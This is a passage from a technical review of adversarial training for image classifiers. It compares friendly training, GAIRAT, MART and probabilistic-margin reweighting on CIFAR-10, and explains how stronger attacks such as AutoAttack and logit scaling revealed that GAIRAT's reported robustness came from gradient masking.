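Friendly training has the best independent tests of the methods in this group. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* added its stopping rule to a well-tuned AT baseline. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, trained both methods five times on each of two networks. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in %:

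| Test | AT, natural | AT, AutoAttack | Friendly, natural | Friendly, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bag of Tricks*, ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 48.51 | 86.52 | 46.60 |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 84.86 | 44.90 | 87.97 | 43.90 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-32-10 | 87.80 | 48.46 | 89.70 | 47.48 |

Friendly training gains two to four points of natural accuracy and loses one to two points of robust accuracy. The loss appears smaller under a weaker attack. In the *Bag of Tricks* test, it was 0.9 points under PGD-10 and 1.9 under AutoAttack. Two other schedules for τ lost about 2.5 points under AutoAttack. These results contradict the original claim that friendly training raises natural accuracy without reducing robustness.

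Friendly training might still gain more accuracy for each point of robustness lost than other methods do. Its ratio of two points gained to one lost is attractive to someone who values both equally. But showing that it improves the trade-off would require showing that AT at a slightly smaller fixed radius, such as 6/255, does worse when both are tuned and tested with AutoAttack. Balaji and colleagues made this kind of comparison only under PGD and with weak baselines.

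The available comparisons suggest that AT is an easy baseline to beat. In the WRN-32-10 test by Wang and colleagues, TRADES scored 86.36% natural accuracy and 53.40% under AutoAttack. Moving from TRADES to friendly training would gain 3.3 points of natural accuracy but lose 5.9 points of robust accuracy, a much worse trade-off than moving from AT. Small changes to AT can also raise natural accuracy with less loss of robustness. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, changing how batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a network's internal values) behaves during the attack raised a Wide ResNet's natural accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 points.

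On this evidence, friendly training mostly trades robustness for natural accuracy, perhaps at a reasonable rate, and reduces the computation needed for training. Later researchers have tended to treat it that way. *Generalist++* (2025) lists it among methods for improving natural accuracy, next to TRADES with a low robustness weight. The idea that images need different treatment has lasted longer than friendly training's stopping rule. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) separates the training examples that matter most for accuracy from those that matter most for robustness, and other work sets the radius by class. Later in 2020, several of the researchers behind friendly training proposed GAIRAT, which treats vulnerable images in nearly the opposite way, attacking them at full strength and giving them larger weights.

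## 2020: weighting examples by distance to the decision boundary

GAIRAT, introduced in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, keeps AT's attack and changes only the instance weights, which fall close to zero for images far from the decision boundary. The researchers wanted to improve robustness with little loss of natural accuracy, the reverse of what friendly training had done. They thought this more interesting because robust accuracy is normally lower than natural accuracy and has more room to improve.

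### Why equal weights might be a mistake

A ResNet-18 easily fits all the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images, but after 100 epochs of AT it still misclassified some of the attacked ones. Larger networks lowered this error only modestly, and a larger attack radius raised it a good deal. At a radius of 16/255, the network did not fully fit even the clean images. To fit an attacked image, a network has to keep its prediction steady over a whole neighbourhood around the image, which the researchers expected to use much more capacity than fitting a single point. They reasoned that a network that cannot fit everything should concentrate on the images that matter most for placing the decision boundary.

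This evidence could reflect either too little capacity or too little training time, and the researchers allowed that longer training might close the gap. The VGG-16 networks of Cheng and colleagues had also fitted nearly all their attacked training images. Robust overfitting casts some doubt on the argument too, because a network that fits its attacked training images far better than new ones seems to have capacity to spare.

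The researchers next divided the images into "attackable" ones, which PGD fools quickly, and "guarded" ones, which it fools slowly or not at all. To check that this split reflects distance from the boundary, they took a ResNet-18 after 30 epochs of AT and counted the PGD steps needed to fool it on 1,000 training images from each class. They then projected the network's ten logits onto a plane. The attackable images lay mostly where two classes met, and cats and dogs overlapped more than cats and ships.

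Guarded images become more common during AT, with a jump at epoch 30, when the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01. After that, most of each batch repeats what the network has already learned, and the remaining attackable images have little influence on the average. The researchers attributed robust overfitting to this imbalance.

Cross-entropy already gives hard examples more weight, which is an obvious objection to reweighting them. In a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the loss does this so strongly that only examples near the boundary affect the result. The researchers replied that AT weakens this weighting, which they called the blocking effect. AT trains the network on the changes that raise the loss most, so the network learns to keep attacked images from reaching a high loss. The size of the loss then becomes a poorer guide to which images matter.

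For example, suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.6 under attack for a guarded image and 0.4 for an attackable one. The gradients with respect to that class's score have magnitudes of 0.4 and 0.6, so the attackable image has only 1.5 times the influence. The paper argues for the blocking effect without measuring it, so it doesn't establish whether AT compresses the losses this much in practice.

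### From PGD steps to weights

GAIRAT therefore ignores the size of the loss and measures difficulty by the geometry value κ, the number of PGD steps that an image survives. For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start the attack from each image, with κ set to 0.
2. Before each of the K PGD steps, add 1 to κ if the network still classifies the current version correctly.
3. Take all K steps, even if the network has already made a mistake, and train on the final version.
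4. Convert κ into a raw weight $w$ and divide it by the total for the batch.
5. Multiply each image's loss by its share of the weight, add up the results and update the network.

An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has a κ of 0. If the third step is the first to fool the network, κ is normally 3, and if no step does, κ is K. Counting adds almost no computation because PGD already runs the network at every step.

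The raw weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where λ is a setting that the user chooses. The table shows a batch of four images with K = 10 and λ = 0. The last column rescales the weights to average 1, so that they are comparable with those in AT.

| κ | 5(1 − 2κ/K) | Raw weight | Share of total weight | Instance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 2.00 |
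| 3 | 2 | 0.98 | 49.1% | 1.96 |
| 7 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.9% | 0.04 |
| 10 | −5 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Two of the four images receive 99% of the weight. Their share of the batch loss is usually even higher, because images that PGD fools quickly also tend to have larger losses. GAIRAT therefore nearly discards the guarded images.

The parameter λ sets the value of κ at which the raw weight falls to one half, which is 5 when λ = 0 and 4 when λ = −1. As λ approaches infinity, the weights become equal and GAIRAT becomes AT. On a ResNet-18, smaller values of λ gave higher robust accuracy under PGD-20 but lower natural accuracy.

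The researchers also tried a straight line, $1 - \kappa/(K+1)$, and the logistic function

$$\sigma\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The tanh version did best under PGD-20. It is the logistic curve with twice the slope and twice the λ, because $(1 + \tanh z)/2 = \sigma(2z)$. With λ = 0, the images with κ of 0 and 3 in the example would together take 79% of the weight under the straight line, 94% under the logistic function and 99% under tanh.

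Dividing by the batch total can make the weighting more extreme than the formula alone would. In a batch of 128 images where one has a κ of 0 and the rest have a κ of 10, the single attackable image gets over 99% of the weight, an instance weight of about 127. If that image also had a κ of 10, every image would count equally again. As guarded images become more common, each update can therefore come to depend on a few images.

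Those images may not be the most useful ones. The general form of the method lets a user discard images far on the wrong side of the boundary, since these may be outliers. GAIRAT as tested does not discard them, so it gives a mislabelled photograph full weight for as long as the network's prediction disagrees with the incorrect label.

The geometry value κ is also a rough measure of distance, which the researchers approximated as κ times the step size. At a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, however, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of its range after four steps. A κ of 8 therefore means that PGD needed more steps to find a misclassified input within that range, not that the boundary is 16/255 away. Later methods replaced the step count with margins in predicted probabilities.

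Early in training, κ mostly reflects a poorly trained network, so GAIRAT has a burn-in period during which every weight is 1. This period lasted 30 of 100 epochs in the ResNet-18 experiments and 60 of 120 in the Wide ResNet experiments. In both cases, the weighting started when the learning rate first fell, which is about when AT is most robust and starts to overfit. A shorter burn-in raised PGD-20 accuracy more but slightly lowered natural accuracy, while a longer one improved robustness only slightly and didn't reduce natural accuracy.

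### The reported gains

The main experiment trained WRN-32-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0 and a radius of 0.031. The table gives median percentages over five runs. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD that makes five 40-step attempts, each from a different random start. GAIR-FAT combines GAIRAT's weights with friendly training.

| Training | Checkpoint | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
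| AT | Best | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| Friendly | Best | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |
| GAIRAT | Best | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| GAIR-FAT | Best | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 |
| AT | Last | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| Friendly | Last | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 |
| GAIRAT | Last | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| GAIR-FAT | Last | 88.44 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT beats AT by 5.9 points under PGD-20 and 4.3 under PGD+, but its natural accuracy is 1.2 points lower. Both robustness gains are much larger than the spread between runs, which was about half a point for GAIRAT.

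The AT baseline is fairly weak, though. It used the same low weight decay as the original friendly training, and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* showed that AT does much better with a higher one. The researchers also chose each best checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy on the test set, which favours a method whose strength is specific to that attack.

These results already suggest that GAIRAT's robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Moving from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowers accuracy at the best checkpoint by 0.7 points for AT and 2.2 for GAIRAT. At the last checkpoint, the drops are 0.7 and 3.4 points. The researchers found that accuracy levelled off when they raised the number of PGD steps to 100, but this shows only that more steps on the same loss find few additional adversarial examples. They also reported that on a ResNet-18 both AT and GAIRAT fell to around 40% under a CW attack,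 which leaves GAIRAT with no clear lead. They attributed this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. Stronger tests in 2021 showed that the problem was much worse than these results indicated.

### Robust overfitting

On the ResNet-18, GAIRAT had higher error than AT on attacked training images and lower error on attacked test images, as expected of a method that reduces overfitting. The pattern held under several learning-rate schedules, on SVHN, and with a VGG-13 and a small convolutional network. On SVHN, AT's natural accuracy also declined late in training, and GAIRAT prevented this.

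The researchers then used the size of the loss gradient at attacked test images as a measure of how sharply the decision boundary bends. Under AT, the gradient jumped in size each time the learning rate fell. It stayed smaller under GAIRAT, which they took as a sign of a smoother boundary. This evidence is ambiguous because gradient masking also makes gradients small.

The Wide ResNet results give less reason to think that GAIRAT prevents overfitting. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-20 falls by 5.2 points for AT and 4.1 for GAIRAT, but under PGD+ it falls by 5.2 and 5.3 points. Stopping AT early also gives higher accuracy under PGD+ than training GAIRAT to the end, with 51.28% at AT's best checkpoint and 50.32% at GAIRAT's last.

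### Adding the weights to friendly training and TRADES

GAIR-FAT uses the same count of the steps each image survives, but ends the attack τ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. In the table, it beats AT on all three measures at both checkpoints. At the best checkpoint, it gains 1.7 points of natural accuracy and 2.2 points under PGD+. This was the paper's strongest evidence for the conjecture that robustness need not reduce accuracy.

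In these runs, τ rose from 0 to 6, whereas the original friendly training raised it only to about 2. With a smaller τ, friendly training on a ResNet-18 didn't overfit, and adding the weights neither helped nor harmed it. So the weights seem to help only when training overfits, which fits the researchers' explanation of why they work. Early stopping also reduces overfitting, so it is the natural method to compare them with.

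With TRADES, they applied the weights to the clean loss, so GAIR-TRADES minimises

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[ w_i \, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) \,\|\, f_\theta(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

over a batch of $m$ images, with weights that average 1. Their reason was that the second term doesn't use the label, so all the information about the correct class comes through the first. As a result, an attackable image gets extra weight when the network learns to classify the clean version, but no extra weight in the term that makes the prediction stable under attack.

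On a WRN-34-10 with β = 6, GAIR-TRADES raised natural accuracy from 84.88% to 86.99% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.43% to 63.32%. Under PGD+, a stronger version of the same attack, accuracy rose from 54.33% to 56.77%, a gain nearly two thirds smaller than under PGD-20.

The only AutoAttack result in the paper comes from a model trained on half a million additional images, with labels assigned by another network. It scored 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for an existing method that used the same images and the TRADES loss. The code released with the paper presents this model as showing the full power of the approach, but its loss uses the weights differently. The robustness term for each image is

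$$w \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{PGD}}) \,\|\, f_\theta(x)\big) + (1-w) \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{CW}}) \,\|\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The two factors always add up to 1, so attackable images no longer count for more than guarded ones. The weight only sets how training on each image is split between its PGD and CW versions. A tie with the existing method under AutoAttack is therefore very weak evidence on whether to favour images near the boundary.

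### MART and confidence on the clean image

A method published earlier in 2020 weights the other half of the TRADES-style loss. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, studied images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. They trained an eight-layer network with AT, then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, treating one of the two sets differently each time, and tested it with PGD-20.

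Leaving the misclassified images unaltered during training reduced robust accuracy drastically, while leaving the correctly classified images unaltered had only a slight effect. This counts against MMA and instance adaptive adversarial training, which train on clean versions of misclassified images. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD-10 made almost no difference, so training seems to require some attack on them, but not a strong one. A penalty for predictions that change under attack helped most when Wang and colleagues applied it to the misclassified images.

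Their method, misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), turns this last result into a loss:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(\tilde{x}, y) + \beta \, \big(1 - p_y(x)\big) \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(\tilde{x})$ are the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked images, and β is 5 in the main experiments. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is the instance weight. A clean image whose correct class is predicted with probability 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while one whose correct class is predicted with probability 0.3 gets 0.7, fourteen times as much.

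BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which adds a second penalty to the usual one:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(\tilde{x}, y) = -\log p_y(\tilde{x}) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{i \ne y} p_i(\tilde{x})\Big)$$

The new term is large when a single wrong class has a high probability. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5, the term adds 0.51 when the most likely wrong class has a probability of 0.4, but only 0.11 when it has a probability of 0.1.

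MART's weights multiply a different term from GAIRAT's and depend only on the clean image, so an image can have a low weight because the network is confident about it, even if PGD fools the network in one step. Unlike GAIRAT's, they vary smoothly and need no burn-in period. MART also doesn't rescale its weights, so the total penalty shrinks as the network becomes more confident, whereas GAIRAT's rescaling means that a low weight for one image leads to a higher weight for another.

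Wang and colleagues found that removing the instance weight, the penalty or both lowered robust accuracy on a ResNet-18, as did replacing BCE with ordinary cross-entropy. The GAIRAT researchers later replaced the instance weight on the penalty, $1 - p_y(x)$, with their own geometric weight and saw little change. When they instead applied their weight to the cross-entropy part of BCE, accuracy under PGD-20 rose.

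On the ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues reported 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20 for MART, compared with 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for AT. On a WRN-34-10, the best checkpoints reached 58.56% for MART, 56.40% for TRADES and 52.68% for AT. MART also passed the usual checks for gradient masking: PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM, attacks with access to the model were stronger than those without, and an attack that uses no gradients was no stronger than PGD.

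Other groups have since compared MART and AT under stronger attacks. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained both in the same setup, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, did so again with three runs of each. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) tested a MART model against an early-stopped AT model. In the table, the strong attack is AutoAttack, except that Gowal and colleagues combined its two gradient attacks with one that targets each wrong class in turn. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in %:

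| Test | AT, natural | AT, PGD | AT, strong | MART, natural | MART, PGD | MART, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 84.85 | – | 50.80 | 80.51 | – | 51.93 |
| *Imbalanced Gradients*, Wide ResNets | 85.52 | 55.80 | 52.34 | 83.62 | 55.84 | 50.94 |
| *Robust Alignment*, ResNet-18 | 82.92 | 51.81 | 46.74 | 77.93 | 53.61 | 46.70 |
| *Robust Alignment*, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 | 55.81 | 50.96 | 82.78 | 58.47 | 50.89 |

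In *Robust Alignment*, MART's advantage of two to three points under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, where it scores between 1.4 points below AT and 1.1 points above it. Its natural accuracy is two to five points lower than AT's. In the setup of Gowal and colleagues, TRADES scored 51.91%, level with MART, and its natural accuracy was about two points higher.

Gowal and colleagues concluded that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as PGD-20. In an extreme case, a very large network trained with additional images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues had not detected this masking in their own checks.

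MART does somewhat better on harder data sets. With the WRN-28-10 in *Robust Alignment*, it beat AT under AutoAttack by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. Its natural accuracy was 3.1 and 2.2 points lower, respectively. With the ResNet-18, the two methods were within about 0.1 points of each other under AutoAttack on both data sets.

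## 2021: stronger attacks undo the reported gains

GAIRAT's lead over AT had already shrunk when its researchers switched from PGD-20 to the stronger PGD+. In 2021, three groups tested GAIRAT with stronger attacks and found it less robust than AT. The first group only had to change PGD slightly.

### The logit-scaling attack

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, ran PGD as usual, except that they multiplied the network's logits by a constant α before the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. The gradient that the attack follows then becomes

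$$\nabla_x \ell = \alpha \Big[ -(1 - p_y) \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i \Big]$$

where the probabilities now come from the scaled logits. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the factor α in front makes no difference. The scaling works through the probabilities, which determine how much effort the attack spends on each wrong class.

Take an image of a cat and a network with three classes:

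| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Probability at a scale of 1 | 0.457 | 0.374 | 0.168 |
| Probability at a scale of 10 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.00004 |

At a scale of 1, almost a third of the attack's upward push goes to "ship", whose score is far below the top score. At a scale of 10, nearly all of it goes to "dog", whose score is the closest to the top.

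This can reverse the direction in which the attack moves a pixel. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one unit raises the dog logit by 0.1, lowers the ship logit by 0.3 and leaves the cat logit unchanged, and that the radius allows three units either way. Brightening the pixel fully raises "dog" to 1.1, which exceeds the 1.0 for "cat". Darkening it fully raises "ship" only to 0.9, so the network still predicts "cat". At a scale of 1, the gradient is 0.374 × 0.1 − 0.168 × 0.3 = −0.013, so PGD darkens the pixel and fails. Taking more steps doesn't help, because the cross-entropy is higher when the pixel is fully darkened (0.92) than when it is fully brightened (0.81). At a scale of 10, the gradient is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel and finds the misclassification.

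Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class stays the same. The attacker uses the scaling only to build the altered image, then feeds that image to the unmodified network.

The attack works well against GAIRAT because GAIRAT-trained networks produce logits that lie close together. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports the average gap between the true class's logit and the highest wrong one on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. On a WRN-34-10, the gap was 0.72 for GAIRAT and 6.96 for AT. Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by ten therefore brings the gap close to AT's. Multiplying AT's logits by ten makes many probabilities so extreme that the true class's part of the gradient rounds to zero, which weakens the attack.

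Hitaj and colleagues described the effect as restoring a masked gradient and cited Croce and Hein as a precedent, but the two cases are opposites. Croce and Hein restored a vanished gradient by dividing logits that were too large, whereas GAIRAT's logits are too close together for cross-entropy to single out the nearest competing class.

### GAIRAT falls below AT

Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone, using the published code, and tested it at a radius of 0.031. The table gives robust accuracy for WRN-32-10 networks at the end of training (all figures in %):

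| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, scale 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Scaling lowers GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-20 by almost ten points, but it makes the attack weaker against AT and much weaker against friendly training. An attacker can choose whichever version is stronger against each network. Under the stronger version, GAIRAT scores 43.89% and AT 46.73%, so GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead of AT to about three points behind.

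The experiment covered only three models of one architecture on one data set. The unscaled figures are medians copied from the original GAIRAT paper, so some of the apparent change may come from comparing different networks. However, Hitaj and colleagues also tried scales from 0.01 to 100 on each model, and this comparison doesn't depend on the copied figures. Under both PGD-20 and PGD+, AT and friendly training had their lowest accuracy at a scale of 1, and GAIRAT had its lowest at 10.

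They found the scale by trial and error and used the same one for every image, so a better attack probably existed. They didn't run AutoAttack but suspected GAIRAT would do badly under it.

### Results under AutoAttack

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues) and *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) soon confirmed the suspicion. Both papers proposed replacements for GAIRAT, which gave their authors an interest in showing it was weak, but both groups included researchers who had worked on GAIRAT. Kanai and colleagues, who had no such connection, later got similar results. The table gives robust accuracy (in %) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Gao and colleagues used 20 PGD steps, and the others used 100.

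| Test | AT, PGD | AT, CW | AT, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, PGD | GAIRAT, CW | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| Gao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| Kanai and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-32-10 | 49.43 | 53.38 | 48.46 | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 |
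| Gao and colleagues, WRN-32-10 | 53.13 | 52.26 | 46.21 | 62.74 | 44.63 | 44.63 |
| Kanai and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 62.9 | 44.4 | 41.8 |

GAIRAT beats AT, which weights examples equally, by 5 to 10 points under PGD. Under AutoAttack it trails AT in every row, by 8 to 16 points in five of the six. Its natural accuracy is also 1 to 3 points lower, so in these results GAIRAT loses natural accuracy without gaining robustness to AutoAttack.

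The exception is the WRN-32-10 result from Gao and colleagues, where the deficit is only 1.6 points. They report the same accuracy for GAIRAT under CW and AutoAttack, 44.63%, with the same spread of 0.18 between runs. In all the other tests, AutoAttack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy at least two points further than CW did, so the repeated figure may be a misprint. Their AT result on that network is also odd, since it is lower than on the smaller ResNet-18. For the ResNet-18 result from Wang and colleagues, another table in their paper gives GAIRAT 36.32% instead of 33.35%, though both figures are far below AT's.

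GAIRAT also fails at less extreme settings. Kanai and colleagues used λ = 3, at which the raw weight falls to one half at κ = 8, compared with κ = 5 in the original Wide ResNet experiments.

GAIRAT also trails AT under AutoAttack on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the three groups found it eight to ten points behind. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues measured 17.54% for GAIRAT and 24.76% for AT, while Kanai and colleagues measured 19.8% and 23.7%. Both groups found GAIRAT behind AT on CIFAR-100 even under PGD. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023), which proposes gentler weights, reports that GAIRAT was 9.6 points less robust than the new method under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10.

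Gao and colleagues found that the problem remained when they added GAIRAT's weights to TRADES. On a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 53.26% to 60.90% under PGD but fell from 48.15% to 35.29% under AutoAttack. On the WRN-32-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.14% to 37.82%. The GAIRAT paper had reported a gain of almost seven points for this combination under PGD-20, but the AutoAttack results show that this gain was a poor measure of its robustness.

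The GAIRAT researchers had reported 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is consistent with these results. Their model had half a million extra training images, and its weights only split the training on each image between a PGD version and a CW version, so images far from the boundary kept their full influence. Hitaj and colleagues had retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone to remove the effect of the extra images.

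### Why PGD overrates GAIRAT

Gradient masking can explain why PGD overestimates GAIRAT's robustness, but not why GAIRAT is actually less robust than AT.

There is good evidence that GAIRAT masks gradients. Kanai and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, GAIRAT had the smallest cross-entropy gradients with respect to the image. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs at random nearby points. On a ResNet-18 trained with AT, SPSA was weaker than PGD, leaving 56.8% of images correctly classified, compared with 52.5% for PGD. Against GAIRAT, SPSA was much stronger, leaving 47.4% compared with 62.0% for PGD. Athalye and colleagues count it as a warning sign of masking when an attack without access to gradients beats one with access.

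However, the masking seems specific to cross-entropy. The CW attack also follows the network's gradients, and it left only 40.0% of images correctly classified, fewer than SPSA did. GAIRAT's logits must therefore have useful gradients, which cross-entropy combines badly, as in the cat example. Kanai and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that the cause is high entropy, meaning predictions spread over many classes. This is much the same explanation, because the cross-entropy gradient is split among the wrong classes when predictions are spread out.

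This also explains why adding more PGD steps had not revealed the weakness. Hitaj and colleagues noted that even 200 small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

### Why GAIRAT is less robust than AT

GAIRAT's real loss of robustness most likely comes from giving too many images too little weight. Gao and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2. If the weights averaged 1, the remaining fifth must have averaged more than 4. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* likewise attributes the poor results of earlier reweighting methods to the small influence they give less vulnerable images.

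Kanai and colleagues found that after AT, the attacked training images formed two groups, one with small gaps between the true class's logit and the highest wrong-class logit, and another with large gaps. After GAIRAT, they formed one group with gaps near zero. GAIRAT had shrunk the gaps of the easy images, which it gave less weight, and failed to enlarge those of the hard ones.

Robustness depends on the size of the logit gap relative to how far an attack can move the logits. A small gap alone doesn't show weakness, since dividing all the logits by ten would shrink every gap without changing any decision. If a change within the radius can lower the true class's logit by at most $a$ and raise any other by at most $b$, then a gap larger than $a + b$ guarantees the right answer. For example, if the gap is 2 and both limits are 0.9, the true class stays at least 0.2 ahead.

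Kanai and colleagues estimated these limits from the size of the logit gradients and counted the images whose gaps were too small. Most of the reweighting methods had more of these images than AT, and methods with many of them in the test set did badly under AutoAttack. The estimates aren't guarantees, because gradients at a single point only approximate how far the logits can move, but they largely answer the objection about scale.

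GAIRAT's weighting rule probably keeps the gaps small. Once ten-step PGD can no longer fool the network on an image, the image's weight drops almost to zero and training does little to widen the gap further. If the gap later shrinks until PGD succeeds again, the weight returns. Images may therefore end up with gaps just large enough to resist the training attack but not a slightly better one. This would explain both the high accuracy under PGD and the low accuracy under AutoAttack, although nobody seems to have checked by tracking individual images through training.

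### Do the weights favour the wrong images?

Gao and colleagues offered a further explanation, that different attacks succeed on different images. They ranked the training images by vulnerability to PGD, using the true class's probability under attack, and again by vulnerability to CW, using the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. The 10,000 most vulnerable images often differed between the two rankings. Weights based on PGD could therefore be too low for images that are vulnerable to CW.

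Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between the two measures. Suppose two attacked images each have a probability of 0.4 for the true class, but the best wrong class has a probability of 0.35 for one image and 0.1 for the other. The images are equally vulnerable by the first measure but very different by the second.

Gao and colleagues also trained GAIRAT with CW in place of PGD, and its robustness under CW dropped just as it had before. If the only problem had been training on the wrong attack, this change should have fixed it. They concluded that GAIRAT's weight function works only for PGD, but the result fits the neglect of easy images at least as well.

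Wang and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the step count κ. In one example, ordinary PGD stalled after about 14 steps and failed to fool the network in 50, so the image looked safe. A version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at step 15. The step count is also the same for images that barely survive all ten steps and those that survive easily, so GAIRAT gives both almost no weight.

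Measuring distance by a margin in predicted probabilities instead of the step count κ, and changing the weight function to match, raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.32% to about 44%. This suggests that using the step count caused some of the loss in accuracy, though the new weight function may explain part of the improvement. The two changes recovered most of the loss, but accuracy remained slightly below the 44.90% for AT.

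### The reply from GAIRAT's researchers

The final version of *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledged that GAIRAT trained with PGD defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. It argued that nobody can expect a defence trained on one attack to withstand every existing attack, and left training with more attacks to future work.

CW and AutoAttack search the same range of changes that GAIRAT was supposed to defend against, so this is not a fair reply. It would be fair if those attacks had used a larger radius or a different kind of change, such as rotating the image. The objective of Mądry and colleagues requires a low loss at the worst point in the range, however an attacker finds it. A network that resists the points PGD finds but fails at others in that range has not achieved the objective.

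Training with one attack can protect against others. Like GAIRAT, AT trains only on PGD, but its accuracy in the table is just one to five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, excluding the doubtful WRN-32-10 row from Gao and colleagues. GAIRAT's accuracy drops by 18 to 24 points in the same tests. Gao and colleagues compared a defence to a barrel, which leaks at its shortest stave.

The logit-scaling attack makes the reply even harder to accept. It is PGD with the same steps and radius as before, and the only change is a constant that scales the logits inside the loss. GAIRAT's advantage therefore held only against PGD on cross-entropy at one scale of the logits, not against PGD in general.

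## 2021 to 2023: better distance measures and gentler weights

GAIRAT probably failed under AutoAttack because the step count κ was a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary and the weight function left most images with almost no influence. Researchers soon replaced the step count with margins in predicted probabilities, and some also kept the weights of easy images from falling too low. These changes recovered most of the lost robust accuracy. With AT, the revised methods still do no better under AutoAttack than equal weights, but with TRADES, two of them gain up to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, usually with some loss of natural accuracy.

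### From step counts to margins

With ten PGD steps, κ can take only eleven values. Wang and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, compared it with a continuous measure. Images with a κ of 7 had values on that measure similar to those with a κ of 9, while images with the same κ often differed widely. κ also depends on the attack's path, because two attacks that begin and end at the same points can cross the boundary after different numbers of steps.

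Their replacement is the probabilistic margin, the predicted probability of the true class minus that of the most likely wrong class:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x, y) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x)$$

The margin runs from −1 to 1. If a network looking at a picture of a cat assigns a probability of 0.6 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog", the margin is 0.3. The margin is 0 on the decision boundary and negative when the network is wrong.

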